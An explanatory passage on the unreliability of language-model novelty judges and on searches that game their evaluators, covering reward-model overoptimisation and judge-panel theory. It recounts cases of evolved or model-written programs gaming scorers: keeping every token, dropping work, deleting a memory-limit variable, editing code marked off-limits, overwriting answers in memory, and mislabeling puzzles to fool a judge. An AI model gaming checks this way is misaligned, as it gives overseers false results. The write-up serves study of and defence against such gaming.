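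GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs when the team switched from the reviewers' choice prompt to the plain question. At most one of two different verdicts on the same pair can be right, so GPT-5.4's average accuracy across the two prompts can be no more than about 72%, whether or not the data set's labels are correct.

### How retrieval makes an old idea look new

To try to improve the judges' accuracy, the team searched for work related to each idea and added five abstracts to the prompt. In the paired format, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on generated ideas by 16 points but made little difference to most other judges. Claude Opus 4.6, the best judge on these pairs, barely improved.

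To find out why, the team examined cases in which retrieval had turned a correct single verdict from GPT-5.4 into a wrong one. One generated idea, ChemoSense, was to learn computer representations of taste and smell by linking them to images, language, sound and molecular structure. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 identified this as a broad combination of known parts and labelled it not novel. With retrieval, it received five papers on subjects such as predicting a smell from a molecule or matching recipes to pictures. None covered the whole combination, so it changed its verdict to novel.

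The mistake is to treat five papers as the whole literature. Almost any idea will pass such a test if it is described specifically enough, because five papers are unlikely to contain every detail. The prompt probably encouraged this mistake by defining novelty relative to the papers provided. The AI Scientist's rule has a similar weakness, because a poor search that finds nothing counts in the idea's favor.

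Retrieval can also make a new idea seem unoriginal. One of the human papers combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions, and a reviewer had praised the combination. GPT-5.4 also judged it new until retrieval supplied one paper on each measure, and then dismissed the idea as a direct combination of the two. In other cases, a single paper with a similar framing was enough for it to treat the rest of the idea as a minor extension.

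These examples come from a close reading of only ten of the 22 cases in which retrieval turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. GPT-5.4's overall score hardly changed, so retrieval must have corrected about as many wrong verdicts.

Unlimited web search didn't solve the problem either. With it, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78 on single verdicts about the set with generated ideas, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Both kinds of search excluded papers from after February 2025 so that the judge wouldn't find early versions of the submissions. Reviewers had no such restriction, so retrieval may work somewhat better in normal use.

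The literature agent in *pAI/MSc* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the central claim is already known, and tries to prove that it is. If the agent succeeds, the system has to reformulate the claim or show how it differs from the earlier result. This should make the agent search harder, but the system will still miss any precedent the agent can't find.

### Reasoning effort and specialised judges

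On single verdicts, switching the judge from high to low reasoning effort lowered its score by at most 7 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 6 points higher at low effort.

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two systems built to judge novelty. One was the AI Scientist's judge, which could search up to ten times. The other was the Idea Novelty Checker from *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), which collects papers, keeps the most relevant, and compares the idea with each of them, using expert-labeled examples. The table gives macro-F1 on the 299 human ideas and the cost of judging all of them with Claude Opus 4.6.

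| Judge | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With GPT-5.4 | Cost with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, low reasoning effort | 74 | 73 | $2.43 |
| Standard prompt, high reasoning effort | 81 | 67 | $13.67 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 56 | 52 | $30.11 |
| AI Scientist's judge | 65 | 48 | $77.91 |

The cheapest set-up beat both specialised judges with either model. Part of the difference may come from the systems' different standards for novelty. The AI Scientist's judge requires enough novelty for a conference or workshop paper, a lower standard than a top conference's. That could explain why it accepted too many ideas with Claude Opus 4.6. But with GPT-5.4 the same judge rejected most of the novel ideas, so the choice of model evidently mattered more than the stated standard.

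### Reluctance to call an idea old

Many systems prompt the judge for a score instead of a yes or no. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), Schopf and Färber present *RINoBench*, a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas from ICLR 2022 and 2023 submissions whose reviewers had largely agreed on their novelty. They converted the reviewers' ratings to a scale from 1, "not novel", to 5, "highly innovative and novel". Each judge received an idea, this scale and an average of about 25 related papers.

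They tested seven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, on 277 of the ideas. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none identified any of the 15 ideas with the lowest score. GPT-5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 over the five scores.

These results look even worse when compared with simple baselines. Choosing one of the five scores at random would give a macro-F1 of about 18. The models' scores were off by about one point on average, while always answering 3 would have been off by 0.86, less than any of the seven models.

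The models' explanations were much better than their scores. The explanations covered most of the points in the reviewers' justifications and seldom contained claims that the idea or the related papers didn't support. Another language model did this checking, so the exact figures are uncertain. Apparently the models could identify what was old and new in an idea but couldn't turn that into the score an expert would give.

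The labels may make the problem look worse than it is. Reviewers had rated novelty and significance together, so a new but unimportant idea could get a low score. Schopf and Färber also wrote the descriptions for their new scale after the reviews, and they defined a 1 as an idea whose every aspect already exists in earlier work. A judge that applies this definition literally will almost never give a 1, even to ideas that reviewers found unoriginal.

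Still, the pattern extends beyond these seven models and this data set. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, had a strong bias toward middle scores on the same benchmark. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared several automatic measures of novelty with 25,139 expert ratings. Language-model judges did especially badly, often because they gave nearly identical, middling scores. They also rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones.

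This reluctance depends on how the question is asked. When Sternlicht's team gave GPT-5.4 only two possible answers and a prompt full of warnings, it labeled too many novel ideas as not novel. A judge's raw score therefore depends on the scale and the wording as well as the idea. In a search, scores bunched around the middle also give selection very little basis for choosing between ideas.

### Experts and models disagree about research questions

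A full research idea is hard to judge quickly because it includes a method. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) studied research questions. They collected 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. For each question, they gave several language models the earlier papers it built on and asked for five new questions. Two language models, in some cases ones that had also generated questions, then scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the earlier work.

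GPT-5.5's questions scored highest. When the two judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' question in 27% of cases. This rose to 49% when they saw all the questions together, mainly because there were fewer ties.

Two experts then compared the questions in 50 of these cases without knowing where each question came from. The table shows which question each evaluator considered less obvious.

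| Evaluator | Authors' question | GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

Both experts preferred the authors' questions, while both models preferred GPT-5.5's. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only 50 cases and two experts, but Gemini and the first expert disagreed almost completely.

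The set-up probably makes the models' preference look stronger than it is. GPT-5.5 had five attempts at each question, and if the judges' own scores decided which attempt was best, that attempt was bound to score well. A language model also reconstructed the human researchers' questions from their published papers, so the wording was not entirely their own. People checked 50 of these reconstructions and found that each matched a question the paper addressed.

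The experts often disagreed on individual pairs. They gave the same answer on 30 of the 50, when their overall preferences alone would produce about 25 matches by chance. Their shared preference for the authors' questions is therefore more trustworthy than either expert's verdict on a particular pair. Their disagreement also limits how well any judge could predict a single expert's answer.

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow, small variations on the papers it had read. The judges could detect this when asked directly, and rated the authors' question as less tied to the earlier papers in 41 and 45 of the 50 cases. But they didn't count narrowness against a question when they scored its novelty.

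Sinhahajari and colleagues then changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's instructions to make it write broader questions. The new questions were broader, but their average originality score, as judged by Gemini itself, fell from 2.39 to 1.90. In a new set of 50 comparisons, the two experts still preferred the authors' questions, 31 to 12 and 28 to 18, so narrowness was only part of what they disliked about Gemini's. The drop in originality scores also suggests that the judge had been scoring specific detail as novelty, much as GPT-5.4 did with the taste and smell project.

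### Six judgments per idea

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce unwanted behavior in language models, such as deception or *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). They took unusual care in comparing the novelty of the agents' methods with that of 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

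Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each judged every idea twice, and the team averaged the six judgments. The judges could search the web. They were told to name the papers they compared each idea with and, before giving a high score, to look for earlier work that made the idea less novel. They rated only the core training mechanism, ignoring how complicated the idea was and whether it worked.

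One scale from 1 to 100 measured how different the idea was from existing methods. Another, also from 1 to 100, measured how surprising the idea would be to a researcher who knew the literature. Both came with descriptions of what each range of scores meant.

This design addresses several of the weaknesses above:

- Averaging six judgments reduces random variation and the influence of any one model's habits.
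- Searching for undercutting work makes it less likely that a judge will rely on a handful of papers that happen to miss the precedent. A person can also check the papers it names.
- Two scales allow a judge to say that an idea is unlike any published method and yet an obvious next step.
- Ignoring complexity should stop an idea from earning points just for having many parts.
- Detailed descriptions of the scores may help with the pull toward the middle, though the team didn't test this.

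Averaging the judges' scores can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. All three are Claude models, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the judges may have favored the agents' ideas for the same reasons that the agents proposed them. The team also used only one wording of each scale and didn't compare the scores with expert ratings. On sycophancy, the agents' winning method scored 39 and the human ideas 36, a difference too small to interpret given the swings that Sternlicht's team found.

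Chen and colleagues used a simpler judge when they added a novelty filter to the search. Agents could try a method only if a single Claude Sonnet 5 judge scored it above 60 for surprise, and they could resubmit rejected proposals without limit. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. This is unsurprising because the filter selected for something very similar. The team also tested the resulting models in simulated conversations, which don't depend on a novelty judge. In these tests, the more novel method worked much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

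## Optimising a judge's score: theory and a controlled test

Higher novelty scores, like those Chen and colleagues got from their filter, may not mean better candidates. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

This can happen in two ways. A judge's scores contain random error, so the top candidate tends to be a lucky one, like the chosen scaffolds in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments. A judge may also have a blind spot, a feature it consistently overrates, and a search that finds this feature will keep and repeat it. Scoring the winner again exposes luck but not a blind spot, which produces the same high score each time. The program that scheduled 3 transactions out of 300 had found a blind spot in a scorer, as had the systems in many of the 26 anecdotes collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

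### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 scores will be on average about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58.

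Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of this is real. With both means at zero, a candidate with score s has

expected true value = s · Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)]

Both variances are 1 here, so the winner's true value and error are each about 2.29. A judge that made no errors would have picked a candidate with a true value of 3.24.

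Under these assumptions, a longer search widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value, because luck inflates the score, but the winner's true value still rises on average. The best of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09, and the best of a million has an average score of about 6.9 and an average true value of about 3.4.

### What a panel of judges can't average away

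The obvious remedy is to average several judgements. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) work out how far this helps. If J judges each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks toward zero as J grows. Otherwise, the variance never falls below ρσ². The table applies this to the example above.

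| Panel | Best score of 1,000 | True value of the winner | Error of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 4 judges, independent errors | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 100 judges, independent errors | 3.26 | 3.23 | 0.03 |
| 4 judges, correlation 0.5 | 4.13 | 2.54 | 1.59 |
| 100 judges, correlation 0.5 | 3.98 | 2.64 | 1.33 |

When half of the error variance is shared among the judges, going from 4 judges to 100 raises the winner's true value by only 0.10. Asking one judge the same question many times has the same limit, because it averages out random variation in the judge's scores but not its consistent biases.

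Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. Suppose four judges all give a research idea 9 out of 10. The idea may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 6 and all four judges overrate it. The scores are identical in both cases, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as a test result or an expert's rating.

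They also bound how much the winner's score can overstate its quality. If the average error has variance v and no long tails, the expected overstatement for the best of K candidates is at most √(2v ln K). For one judge and 1,000 candidates, the bound is 3.7 and the actual overstatement is 2.29. The bound also holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if each new candidate's error still averages zero given the search's history so far.

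Evolution can easily break that condition. If a parent scored well because of a turn of phrase that the judge overrates, its child probably has that phrase too, so the child's expected error is no longer zero. The child doesn't inherit random error from a single reading of its parent.

### When true quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens under much heavier selection. They studied *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true quality. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and used their scores as the proxy to optimise.

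In one set of experiments, a language model wrote up to 60,000 answers and the proxy selected the one it scored highest. In another, reinforcement learning trained the language model to raise the proxy's score. The proxy's score kept rising in both, while true quality rose and then fell.

For picking the best of n, they found that the gain in true quality follows

R = d(α − βd), where d = √[ln n − (n − 1)/n]

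Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output, and α and β depend on the proxy. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. When picking from independent samples, quality declines slowly as n grows past the peak. If quality peaks at the best of 150 answers, it takes roughly 25 million answers to lose the whole gain.

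Independent noise like that in the example above can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped improving the answers.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, reached higher peaks of true quality. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The formula for reinforcement learning suggests that retraining the proxy on fresh labels during optimisation would delay the fall in true quality, but wouldn't remove the part of the gap that comes from noise.

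Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true quality it reached. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raised it a little less than the one before. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. In their simplified theory, the number of answers worth sampling grows about in proportion to the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and searching far beyond that number mostly optimises the proxy's mistakes.

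Both studies treat one model's scores as the ground truth, and their proxies are trained reward models. A novelty judge is usually a general language model with a prompt, and nobody can count the comparisons that shaped its judgments.

### Wrong answers that convince every judge

Arithmetic problems have an answer key, so researchers can measure correctness without relying on a model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school problems and judge its own answers without seeing the key. Zhou then used training to make the accepted answers more likely. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

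In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's acceptance rate tracked accuracy, so rewarding acceptance caused the inflation.

Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel of three model families that had to agree unanimously accepted 65%, up from 44%, averaged over three runs. The search had increased the shared error shown in the table above.

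Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that left no room for reasoning. When the model could reason, it got most problems right and the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to about 10 points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be largest in searches where good candidates are rare.

Telling the judge to work out the problem and compare results didn't help, as it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2% of them. This method works only when the judge can answer the question by itself, and "Is this idea interesting?" has no answer to work out in advance.

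### Hypotheses with a known truth

Research hypotheses are closer to what a novelty judge rates, but checking one usually takes an experiment. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) avoided running new experiments by using two benchmarks for which other researchers had already run them all. They also pre-registered the study, writing down their predictions and criteria before each stage.

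NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks on three sets of images. The networks differ in six connections, each of which carries one of five operations, including "none", which removes the connection. HPOBench lists the accuracy of 30,000 settings of a simpler network on three other tasks.

Each hypothesis in this study is that a change helps more, or less, under some condition. For example, setting connection 2 to a 3×3 convolution might help less when connection 0 is missing. To check this, Yang and Shi use all 12,500 networks in which the change is possible, and compare its average effect in the 2,500 that lack connection 0 with its average effect in the rest. The differences are −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57 percentage points on the three sets of images. A hypothesis counts as true only if the difference is at least 2 points on all three sets, so this one narrowly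 fails.

Of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true (11%). For HPOBench, with a threshold of half a point, 41 of 296 are true (14%). *Precision* is the share of a run's claims that are true.

### Evolving a harness for the judge

Yang and Shi then evolved a harness, which here means the instructions and steps around the model that writes the hypotheses. A harness sets the roles the model plays, how many claims it drafts and the rule for choosing among them, and it includes up to 150 words of strategy. The baseline was direct generation, a single request for ten hypotheses.

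The search was small, with only three rounds. In each round, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed three modified harnesses, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran each one six times on NAS-Bench-201. Opus also judged each set of hypotheses, rating novelty and quality separately from 1 to 10. The best harness of a round replaced the current one if its total was higher.

The team tested the evolved harness in new runs and applied it unchanged to HPOBench and to two other models, Opus and GPT-6 Astra. Each cell of the table shows the average over 24 runs, first for direct generation and then for the evolved harness. The last column shows the number of true claims that a panel of other models had rated less than 50% likely.

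| Benchmark | Model writing the claims | Precision | Judge's total (2–20) | Unexpected true claims per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet | 79% → 43% | not judged at first | 3.54 → 4.25 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus | 87% → 28% | 8.25 → 8.88 | 6.96 → 2.75 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT | 69% → 26% | 8.04 → 8.63 | 4.08 → 2.58 |
| HPOBench | Sonnet | 82% → 43% | 8.12 → 9.17 | 5.33 → 4.33 |
| HPOBench | Opus | 90% → 42% | 8.17 → 9.96 | 5.38 → 4.25 |
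| HPOBench | GPT | 89% → 35% | 8.33 → 8.63 | 3.33 → 3.50 |

The judge's total score rose in every pair, including one that it didn't score until a later round. Precision fell by between 46% and 68%. Yang and Shi had predicted both effects.

The evolved harness produced fewer unexpected true claims in four of the six pairs and only modestly more in the other two. In most pairs, then, it didn't provide the increase in surprising true claims for which a scientist might accept many false ones.

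### What the novelty rating rewarded

In an earlier test of 72 runs, before any optimisation, the judge's quality rating rose with the number of true claims in a set (a correlation of 0.53). Its novelty rating was higher when other models had rated the claims less likely (a correlation of −0.58 with likelihood, or −0.74 with a corrected measure of likelihood).

The evolved strategy followed this preference. It banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious": those in which the effect of changing a connection depends on the operation being replaced, and those with a condition that leaves the changed part of the network unused. On NAS-Bench-201, claims of the first kind are true 27.5% of the time. Claims that remove another connection, which include many of the second kind, are true 17.3% of the time. All other claims are true only 6.7% of the time, and their share of Sonnet's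 claims rose from 3% to 74%. The selection rule also favoured claims that an informed expert could bet for or against.

On HPOBench, the evolved harness shifted toward riskier kinds of claim and also picked worse claims within the same kind. All its claims had a condition about a different setting from the one being changed. Direct generation also made many claims of this kind, and 80% to 96% of them were true, compared with 35% to 43% of the evolved harness's. On NAS-Bench-201, direct generation made too few of the riskier claims to separate the two effects.

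### What a second judge said

The strategy also told the model how to explain each claim, including why the opposite might seem plausible. To test whether Opus was rewarding the explanations, Yang and Shi removed them and had it judge the sets again. Opus still clearly preferred the evolved sets in four of the six pairs, and in all six the gain was in novelty rather than quality.

They then gave the original prompt to GPT-6 Astra. In all six pairs, it rated the evolved sets 0.83 to 1.08 points higher for novelty and 0.54 to 1.00 points lower for quality. The two changes nearly cancelled, so its total score rose by at most 0.33.

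A second judge from another company therefore didn't correct the novelty rating, because it had the same preference. It did detect a problem with the claims, but adding the quality and novelty ratings together hid this. A search that instead required a minimum quality rating from GPT might have rejected the evolved harness, but nobody has tried it.

These results all come from one harness, produced by one run of the optimiser. Its effect carried over across three models and two benchmarks, but those tests aren't six independent attempts at optimising for a judge. Another limitation is that Opus was the optimiser, the judge and one of the models writing claims. Yang and Shi conclude that optimising for a judge can reduce precision, but that they can't tell from their study how often it does.

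### Novel and improbable

A search that rewards improbable claims tends to collect false ones. If informed readers are well calibrated, one in five of the claims they consider 20% likely is true, so keeping ten such claims because they look novel yields two true ones on average. To do better, the search needs information that the readers lack.

Yang and Shi found some evidence that a search can use such information. In a separate run, the optimiser's score counted only true claims that other models had considered unlikely. The run produced a harness that tells the model to draft 30 claims and keep 10, choosing those it believes but expects other models to doubt. With Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, precision rose from 79% to 83%, and the number of unexpected true claims rose from 3.54 to 5.17.

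A fifth of the claims it kept were of the risky kind that is true 6.7% of the time overall, but 77% of those it kept were true, compared with 40% for the harness evolved for the judge. So keeping improbable claims isn't a mistake in itself, as long as the selection takes truth into account. This result is also narrow, because it comes from one of two optimiser runs, with one model and one benchmark, and a few claims that recur across runs account for much of the gain. It isn't clear why the instruction works, because the kept claims didn't match the beliefs that Sonnet stated separately.

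A score that accounts for truth can still mislead if it rewards surprise too much. Yang and Shi's main measure is the number of true claims minus the number the panel expected to be true. On NAS-Bench-201, GPT's direct claims were true about as often as expected, so the score was near zero. With the harness evolved for the judge, the panel expected only about 1.5 of GPT's ten claims to be true, but 2.6 were, so the score rose by about 1 while precision fell to 26%. Yang and Shi therefore count a gain as an improvement only if precision is at least 80% of the baseline's.

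A research idea usually contains a prediction that some method will work, though the idea itself isn't true or false in the way these claims are. Reviewers who call an idea surprising may partly mean that they wouldn't have expected it to work, and often it won't. Yang and Shi recommend that anyone who reports novelty scores also report precision on whatever part of the output can be checked.

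## Case reports: searches that gamed their evaluators, and the repairs

Yang and Shi designed their study to test whether a judge's score would mislead a search. Most of the researchers in the following cases were trying to build something else, and learned that their search had gamed its evaluator when a result looked wrong. These cases are less controlled than an experiment, but the researchers describe in detail how each exploit arose and what people did about it.

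### Puzzles with false labels

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short test, and solving it means writing a program whose output passes. ACES looks for puzzles that are hard, solvable and different from each other.

ACES measures a puzzle's difficulty by having a language model try it 50 times. If every attempt fails, ACES discards the puzzle. Otherwise, the puzzle scores higher the more often the model fails.

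ACES relies for variety on a judge, a separate language model call that labels each puzzle with the skills it requires, from a list of 20 that includes recursion and geometry. Each combination of skills is one of 21,700 cells in an archive like that of MAP-Elites. To make new puzzles, ACES picks a cell at random, takes examples from the three nearest occupied cells, and prompts the generator for puzzles that need the chosen cell's skills.

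In early experiments, the generator often wrote a simple, generic puzzle and a description that listed all the requested skills. For example, it might describe a puzzle about reversing a word as an exercise in recursion, geometry and hashing. The judge copied the list, so ACES filed the puzzle under a rare combination of skills that solving it didn't require. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, say that most of the archive's cells filled up this way. The archive looked very diverse, but it mostly held irrelevant code with false labels.

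The difficulty score couldn't prevent this. An easy puzzle scores badly, but ACES compares puzzles only within a cell, and a mislabeled puzzle was often the only one in a rare cell. Whenever ACES took an example from that cell, it had to use that puzzle, and the generator then imitated the misleading description.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the repair was to hide the generator's comments so that the judge received only the code. The original paper reports a slightly different repair, in which another model call describes the finished puzzle for the judge without being told which skills ACES had requested. The generator and judge had always been separate calls, but this wasn't enough because the generator could still slant the judge's evidence.

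Pourcel and colleagues write that their repair "mitigates" the problem, but they don't report how many labels were wrong before or after it. They also warn that a search can game any kind of AI feedback. As a precaution, they also measured diversity with embeddings that the search hadn't used.

### Rainbow Teaming

Rainbow Teaming tests a language model for weaknesses by searching for inputs that make it respond unsafely. At first, a second model scored how unsafe each response was. The search drifted toward unusual inputs that this evaluator misjudged, and the archive filled with inputs that had in fact produced safe responses.

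The team replaced the scores with a judge that makes comparisons. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that this judge "proved more resilient", but the account includes no numbers. Comparison may not help as much elsewhere. In tests by Sternlicht's team, it didn't make verdicts on generated research ideas steadier.

### Programs that kept every token

A scorer can leave something unchecked even when it doesn't rely on a candidate's description. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that save memory in language models. The KV cache holds numbers that a model stores for every token it reads, and for long texts it can take up more memory than the model itself. Each candidate program chose which tokens to keep in the cache, and the scorer measured how well the model could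 then find information in the text.

The team ran four searches with OpenEvolve. In two of them, the best program scored 95.6 on the full test while supposedly discarding 88% of the tokens. The model scores 95.7 when it discards nothing, so the team became suspicious, checked which tokens the two programs kept, and found that both kept all of them.

The original code put the most important tokens at the end of a list and returned only that part. Given five tokens with importance 3, 9, 1, 7 and 4, and room for two, it might arrange them as 1, 3, 4, 7, 9 and return the last two. A mutation had deleted the few characters that cut the list, so the programs returned the whole list, and the scorer never checked its length.

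After the team put the missing characters back, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best existing method scored 70.6 on the same test, and the program that scored 27.0 did worse than all five existing methods in the comparison.

The same exploit spoiled a longer search. By iteration 1,073, it had found a program that scored 90.7, about half a point below the team's best rule. At iteration 1,264, a program that kept every token scored 95.6 and replaced it as the best. The search didn't retain the genuine program, and the team had to go back to iteration 1,073 for the result they report.

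This time, the model mutated code it wasn't supposed to edit. Markers in the file showed which part was editable, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention them, and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce them.

### Work that the scorer didn't count

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried three open-source search systems on ten problems from computer systems research. One problem concerned language models that contain many subnetworks, called experts, but use only a few for each token. Busy experts need copies on several processors. The evolved program decides how many copies each expert gets and which processors hold them, and it scores well if it runs fast and spreads the load evenly.

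One program achieved an even load by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which removed most of the work and made the rest easier to balance. Cheng and colleagues repaired the scorer by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

In another task, the search was supposed to find cheap routes for sending data between clouds. One program cut the cost by 90%, partly by not sending some of the data. These programs resemble the one that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions in the equal-budget experiments. In each case, the scorer measured how well a program did its work but not whether it did all of it.

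A third exploit occurred in a task that involved placing models on processors with limited memory. A program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, then caught and ignored the resulting error.

### Exploits reported by mathematicians

Searches can game scorers on mathematical problems too. A construction either satisfies the conditions or doesn't, but a scorer may only be able to test them approximately. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe a "cheating phenomenon" that they saw when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. One cause was scorers that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

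Suppose a function must never be negative, but the scorer checks it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, yet it falls to −1 halfway between them. A finer grid wouldn't close the loophole, since a function that oscillates faster would still pass. Searches also exploited scorers that called cheap language models, whose answers were unreliable.

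*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve. It calls gaming "a frequent failure pattern". One mathematician reported a program that created a new type of list and redefined what "length" meant for it. A scorer that measured a construction by its length would then receive whatever number the program was written to return.

FunSearch had similar trouble. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues about programs that altered their own inputs or returned complex numbers where the scorer expected real ones. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. FunSearch's 512-member cap set is still valid, and anyone can check it.

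Evolutionary search can game a scorer without a language model. In 2002, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that produced a steady wave. The winning circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output fluctuated rapidly. It was a radio receiver that picked up signals from computers in the laboratory, and these looked stable during the 2 milliseconds that the scorer sampled. A language model adds a wider choice of exploits. For example, it can write a new type of list with its own definition of length, which randomly replacing part of a program's syntax tree will hardly ever produce.

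### How selection spreads an exploit

One inflated score can quickly take over a search. In the circle-packing experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, each island held at most five programs, and the next parent had a 70% chance of coming from the top fifth by score, which was the single best program. If that program's score was inflated, most of the island's next mutations would likely start from it.

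Many of the offspring inherit the exploit along with the high score. As they replace programs without the exploit on the island, they also make up more of the remaining 30% of parents. After every 50 candidates, the system also copies top programs to neighbouring islands.

The mislabeled puzzles in ACES spread without high scores. The system chose its target cells at random and took examples from nearby cells, so a puzzle could become a frequent example just by being in a sparsely filled part of the archive. A search that rewards both quality and difference can therefore spread false labels as well as false scores.

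A team that corrects the evaluator during a run also has to re-evaluate the archive or start over, because the archive still holds the exploit's descendants with their old scores or labels. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve often launched a short trial run, watched what it exploited, and restarted with a modified set-up.

### Checking the output independently

Poudel and colleagues changed their evaluator to reject any program that doesn't return exactly the required number of tokens, with no duplicates and no positions outside the text. The rule is slightly looser for programs that keep or drop tokens in blocks. The evidence that this repair works is about as good as it could be, because a program that keeps every token cannot pass. The requirement that every expert gets a copy is equally secure. But each check covers only the property it tests, and both teams added theirs after a program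 had exploited the lack of one.

Poudel and colleagues treat a program that fails a check as invalid, not just as poor. Cheng and colleagues recommend reducing its score instead, so that the search can still use any good ideas in the program. This helps when a program fails by accident, but it is risky when the violation raises the program's score. If a program gains 20 points by dropping some of the data and the penalty is 10, selection still favours that program.

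Some checks can detect a false score without knowledge of the exploit. In circle packing, the circles don't overlap, so their total area can't exceed the area of the square, which is 1. The radii of 26 circles therefore can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88, and any higher score must be false.

The most thorough check is a proof that doesn't rely on the scorer. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems was to find small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite grid whose coordinates wrap around. AlphaEvolve produced a construction in three dimensions for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a reasoning model, then derived a formula for the number of points, with a proof:

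p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points in the grid, which matches a direct count of the points in the construction. The team compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, they also had AlphaProof, another AI system, translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This worked because the proof was elementary. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and the counts had no exact formula to be compared with, so Georgiev and colleagues checked the proof by hand. Nobody has an equivalent of either method for checking a story or a research idea.

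### Limiting which code may change

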